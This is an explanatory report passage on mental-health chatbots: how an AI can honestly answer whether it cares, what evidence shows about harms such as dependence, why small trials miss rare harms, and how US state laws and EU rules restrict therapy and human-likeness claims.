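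A model can no longer avoid the subject when a user asks directly, "Do you care about me?" Nobody can support a plain yes, and a plain no, though safer, also goes beyond what anyone has shown. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) would probably prefer the no. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a report by a work group of American psychologists, they write that a model can receive a patient's every word and "still have nothing at stake in what happens next", and that better systems won't change this. That is a philosophical position, which the report doesn't prove.

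The user doesn't need that argument resolved. They do need to know some practical facts, such as whether the product will remember them and whether any person will notice if they disappear. A truthful reply could be:

> I'm an AI, and I don't know whether anything in me counts as caring. My developers trained me to sound this way, so my kind tone doesn't prove that I care. I can keep working on this with you now. But nobody here will notice if you don't come back, and you deserve someone who would. Is there anyone you could tell about today?

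The sentence about nobody noticing has to be true of the product. If a clinician reads the conversations, the reply should say that instead. Someone who asks the question may be in danger. If so, the model should ask about their safety before explaining anything about itself.

### What to say about harm

Diel and colleagues found 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health. The 32 conceptual ones named 22 types of harm, including false information, excessive agreement, dependence, privacy breaches and the sudden loss of a service. The reviewers call this conceptual work speculative because no one knows how often most of these harms occur or how severe they are.

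| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested responses to invented cases; two studied patients' interactions with chatbots |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 were surveys of people at one time, which can't show what causes what |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six were conceptual and one tested models on invented conversations |

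In some experiments, people who handed thinking tasks to a chatbot later did worse on similar tasks themselves. This is the best-supported harm, though it has little to do with therapy. Tests with invented cases show that models can respond badly to someone in crisis, but not whether a real user would follow the bad advice. The only survey among these studies suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content, but no study has measured how much damage such content does.

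Alarming figures about dependence can mislead. In one study of 1,000 users, 76% had light to moderate dependence according to a questionnaire the study team wrote. Researchers have not checked such questionnaires against clinical assessments, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of users have a disorder. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In that study, dependence looked more like a sign of existing distress than a cause of it.

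Press reports add cases of harm but don't show how often it occurs. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases, some of them suicides. Chung (2026) argues that systematic research and formal safety monitoring are needed to find out whether harms reported in the media match real clinical risks.

It would be wrong to conclude from this that chatbots are safe. Small trials can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a proportion *p* of its users. The chance that a trial with *n* users sees no cases at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

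*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 100 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be 3%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 people harmed among a million users, and ruling it out takes about 3,000 users without a case. Serious crises also happen without chatbots, so researchers would need an even larger trial with a comparison group to tell how many the chatbot caused.

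The people at greatest risk rarely appear in trials. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. At that rate, a trial would include about one such person for every 670 ordinary users, and many trials exclude them on purpose. The estimate doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people may have been unwell before they used it.

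A company can honestly claim that "no serious harms occurred" only if it adds how many people took part, for how long, whom it excluded and who monitored the participants. It should also report how many people got worse and how many left, and say that the rate of rare harms is unknown. Companies can disclose some risks without waiting for more research. For example, any company that invites people to confide in a product every day can tell them what will happen if the product shuts down. When a companion app called Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, and some compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

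In a 2025 review of 160 studies, 16% of the studies of chatbots based on language models had tested whether symptoms improved. Critics often misstate this figure, which SmarterArticles traced to the review, as the share of such chatbots that have had rigorous clinical testing. The share among products that people use is probably lower, because most untested apps never appear in a journal.

In their harm review, Diel and colleagues left out articles about benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies. They warn against using the review to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits.

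### Which claims the law restricts

American states have mostly regulated claims about what a chatbot is, and have paid less attention to claims about how well it works. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Several of them are modeled on an Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The Act defines therapy by its purpose, which is to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, so calling a product "coaching" may not exempt it. But the Act does exempt public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so whether the same exercises are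 legal could apparently depend on how they are described.

The Act also prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI engage in therapeutic communication with their clients, which it defines to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". It is less clear about the arrangement in the Stockholm trial, where a psychologist approved each message the AI wrote. One clause forbids AI treatment recommendations that no professional has reviewed, which suggests reviewed ones are acceptable, but another limits AI to support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication.

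Other states' laws differ from the Illinois one:

- **Nevada** prohibits companies from stating or implying that an AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*. It also prohibits systems programmed to provide professional mental health care.
- **Tennessee** prohibits AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) explains. It restricts a claim, so calling it a ban on AI therapy is itself an overstatement.
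- **Rhode Island** follows Illinois closely. Moen gives its starting date as June 2026, but Becker's Behavioral Health gives January 2027.
- **Nebraska** doesn't allow a conversational AI to represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026).
- **Utah** permits mental health chatbots but regulates them. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, after seven days away and whenever a user asks. A product counts as a mental health chatbot if a reasonable person would believe it can help with a mental health condition, whatever its maker calls it.

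California has taken a middle course. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill, now law, stops AI developers from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence, in advertising or in the product. A separate law requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A stricter bill would have banned companies from offering or advertising therapy by companion chatbot, according to its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

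More disclosure rules take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027, and Oregon will let users sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that New York will prohibit companion chatbots from pretending to be human with children.

| Claim | Rules that restrict it |
|---|---|
| "This is a therapist" | Nevada, Tennessee and California |
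| "This provides therapy" | Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont, Colorado, Nevada and, for professional care, Nebraska |
| Letting users think it is human | Utah, Nebraska, California and the European Union |
| "It cuts depression by half" | General laws against deceptive advertising, and medical device law |
| "I care about you" | Utah's law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but has no rule about claims of feeling |

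Claims about effectiveness fall mainly under older federal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have reliable scientific evidence before they make health claims. An advertisement can deceive even with an accurate number, as it would if it reported a 51% improvement but left out the waiting list. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to treat a disorder, and it can infer that intention from the maker's claims. Companies therefore have a reason to promise "wellbeing" instead of treatment for depression, even when their users are depressed. Diel and colleagues note that an FDA advisory committee has called for mental health products based on language models to be safe.

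States can also use their general consumer laws. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The law firm ZwillGen compares California's disclosure rule to the European one. Both rules address mistaking a machine for a person, but they don't help a user who knows it is a machine and wonders whether it cares.

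### What professional bodies advise

Diel and colleagues note that the American Psychological Association and the World Health Organization have both warned about using these chatbots for mental health. The most detailed recent guidance is the September 2026 report by Cooper and colleagues, a group in the association's psychotherapy division, though it isn't official association policy. The group wants psychologists to warn clients about AI advice on mental health and to press lawmakers to stop AI from presenting itself as a licensed professional. It also wants patients to know how their therapist uses AI and to have a real chance to refuse.

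Professionals also make some claims that go beyond the evidence. Cooper and colleagues call the relationship "the mechanism through which this work succeeds", although alliance research has not established that the relationship causes most of the improvement. One section of their report describes AI tools as unfamiliar with treatment protocols, but in 2024 six language models outscored trainee therapists on a written test of behavioural activation.

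Their principle of accountability is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how therapy works or what a model feels. A qualified person should remain responsible for clinical decisions, whatever software informed those decisions. A company that appoints such a person and gives them the time and authority to act can truthfully tell its users who is responsible for their care.
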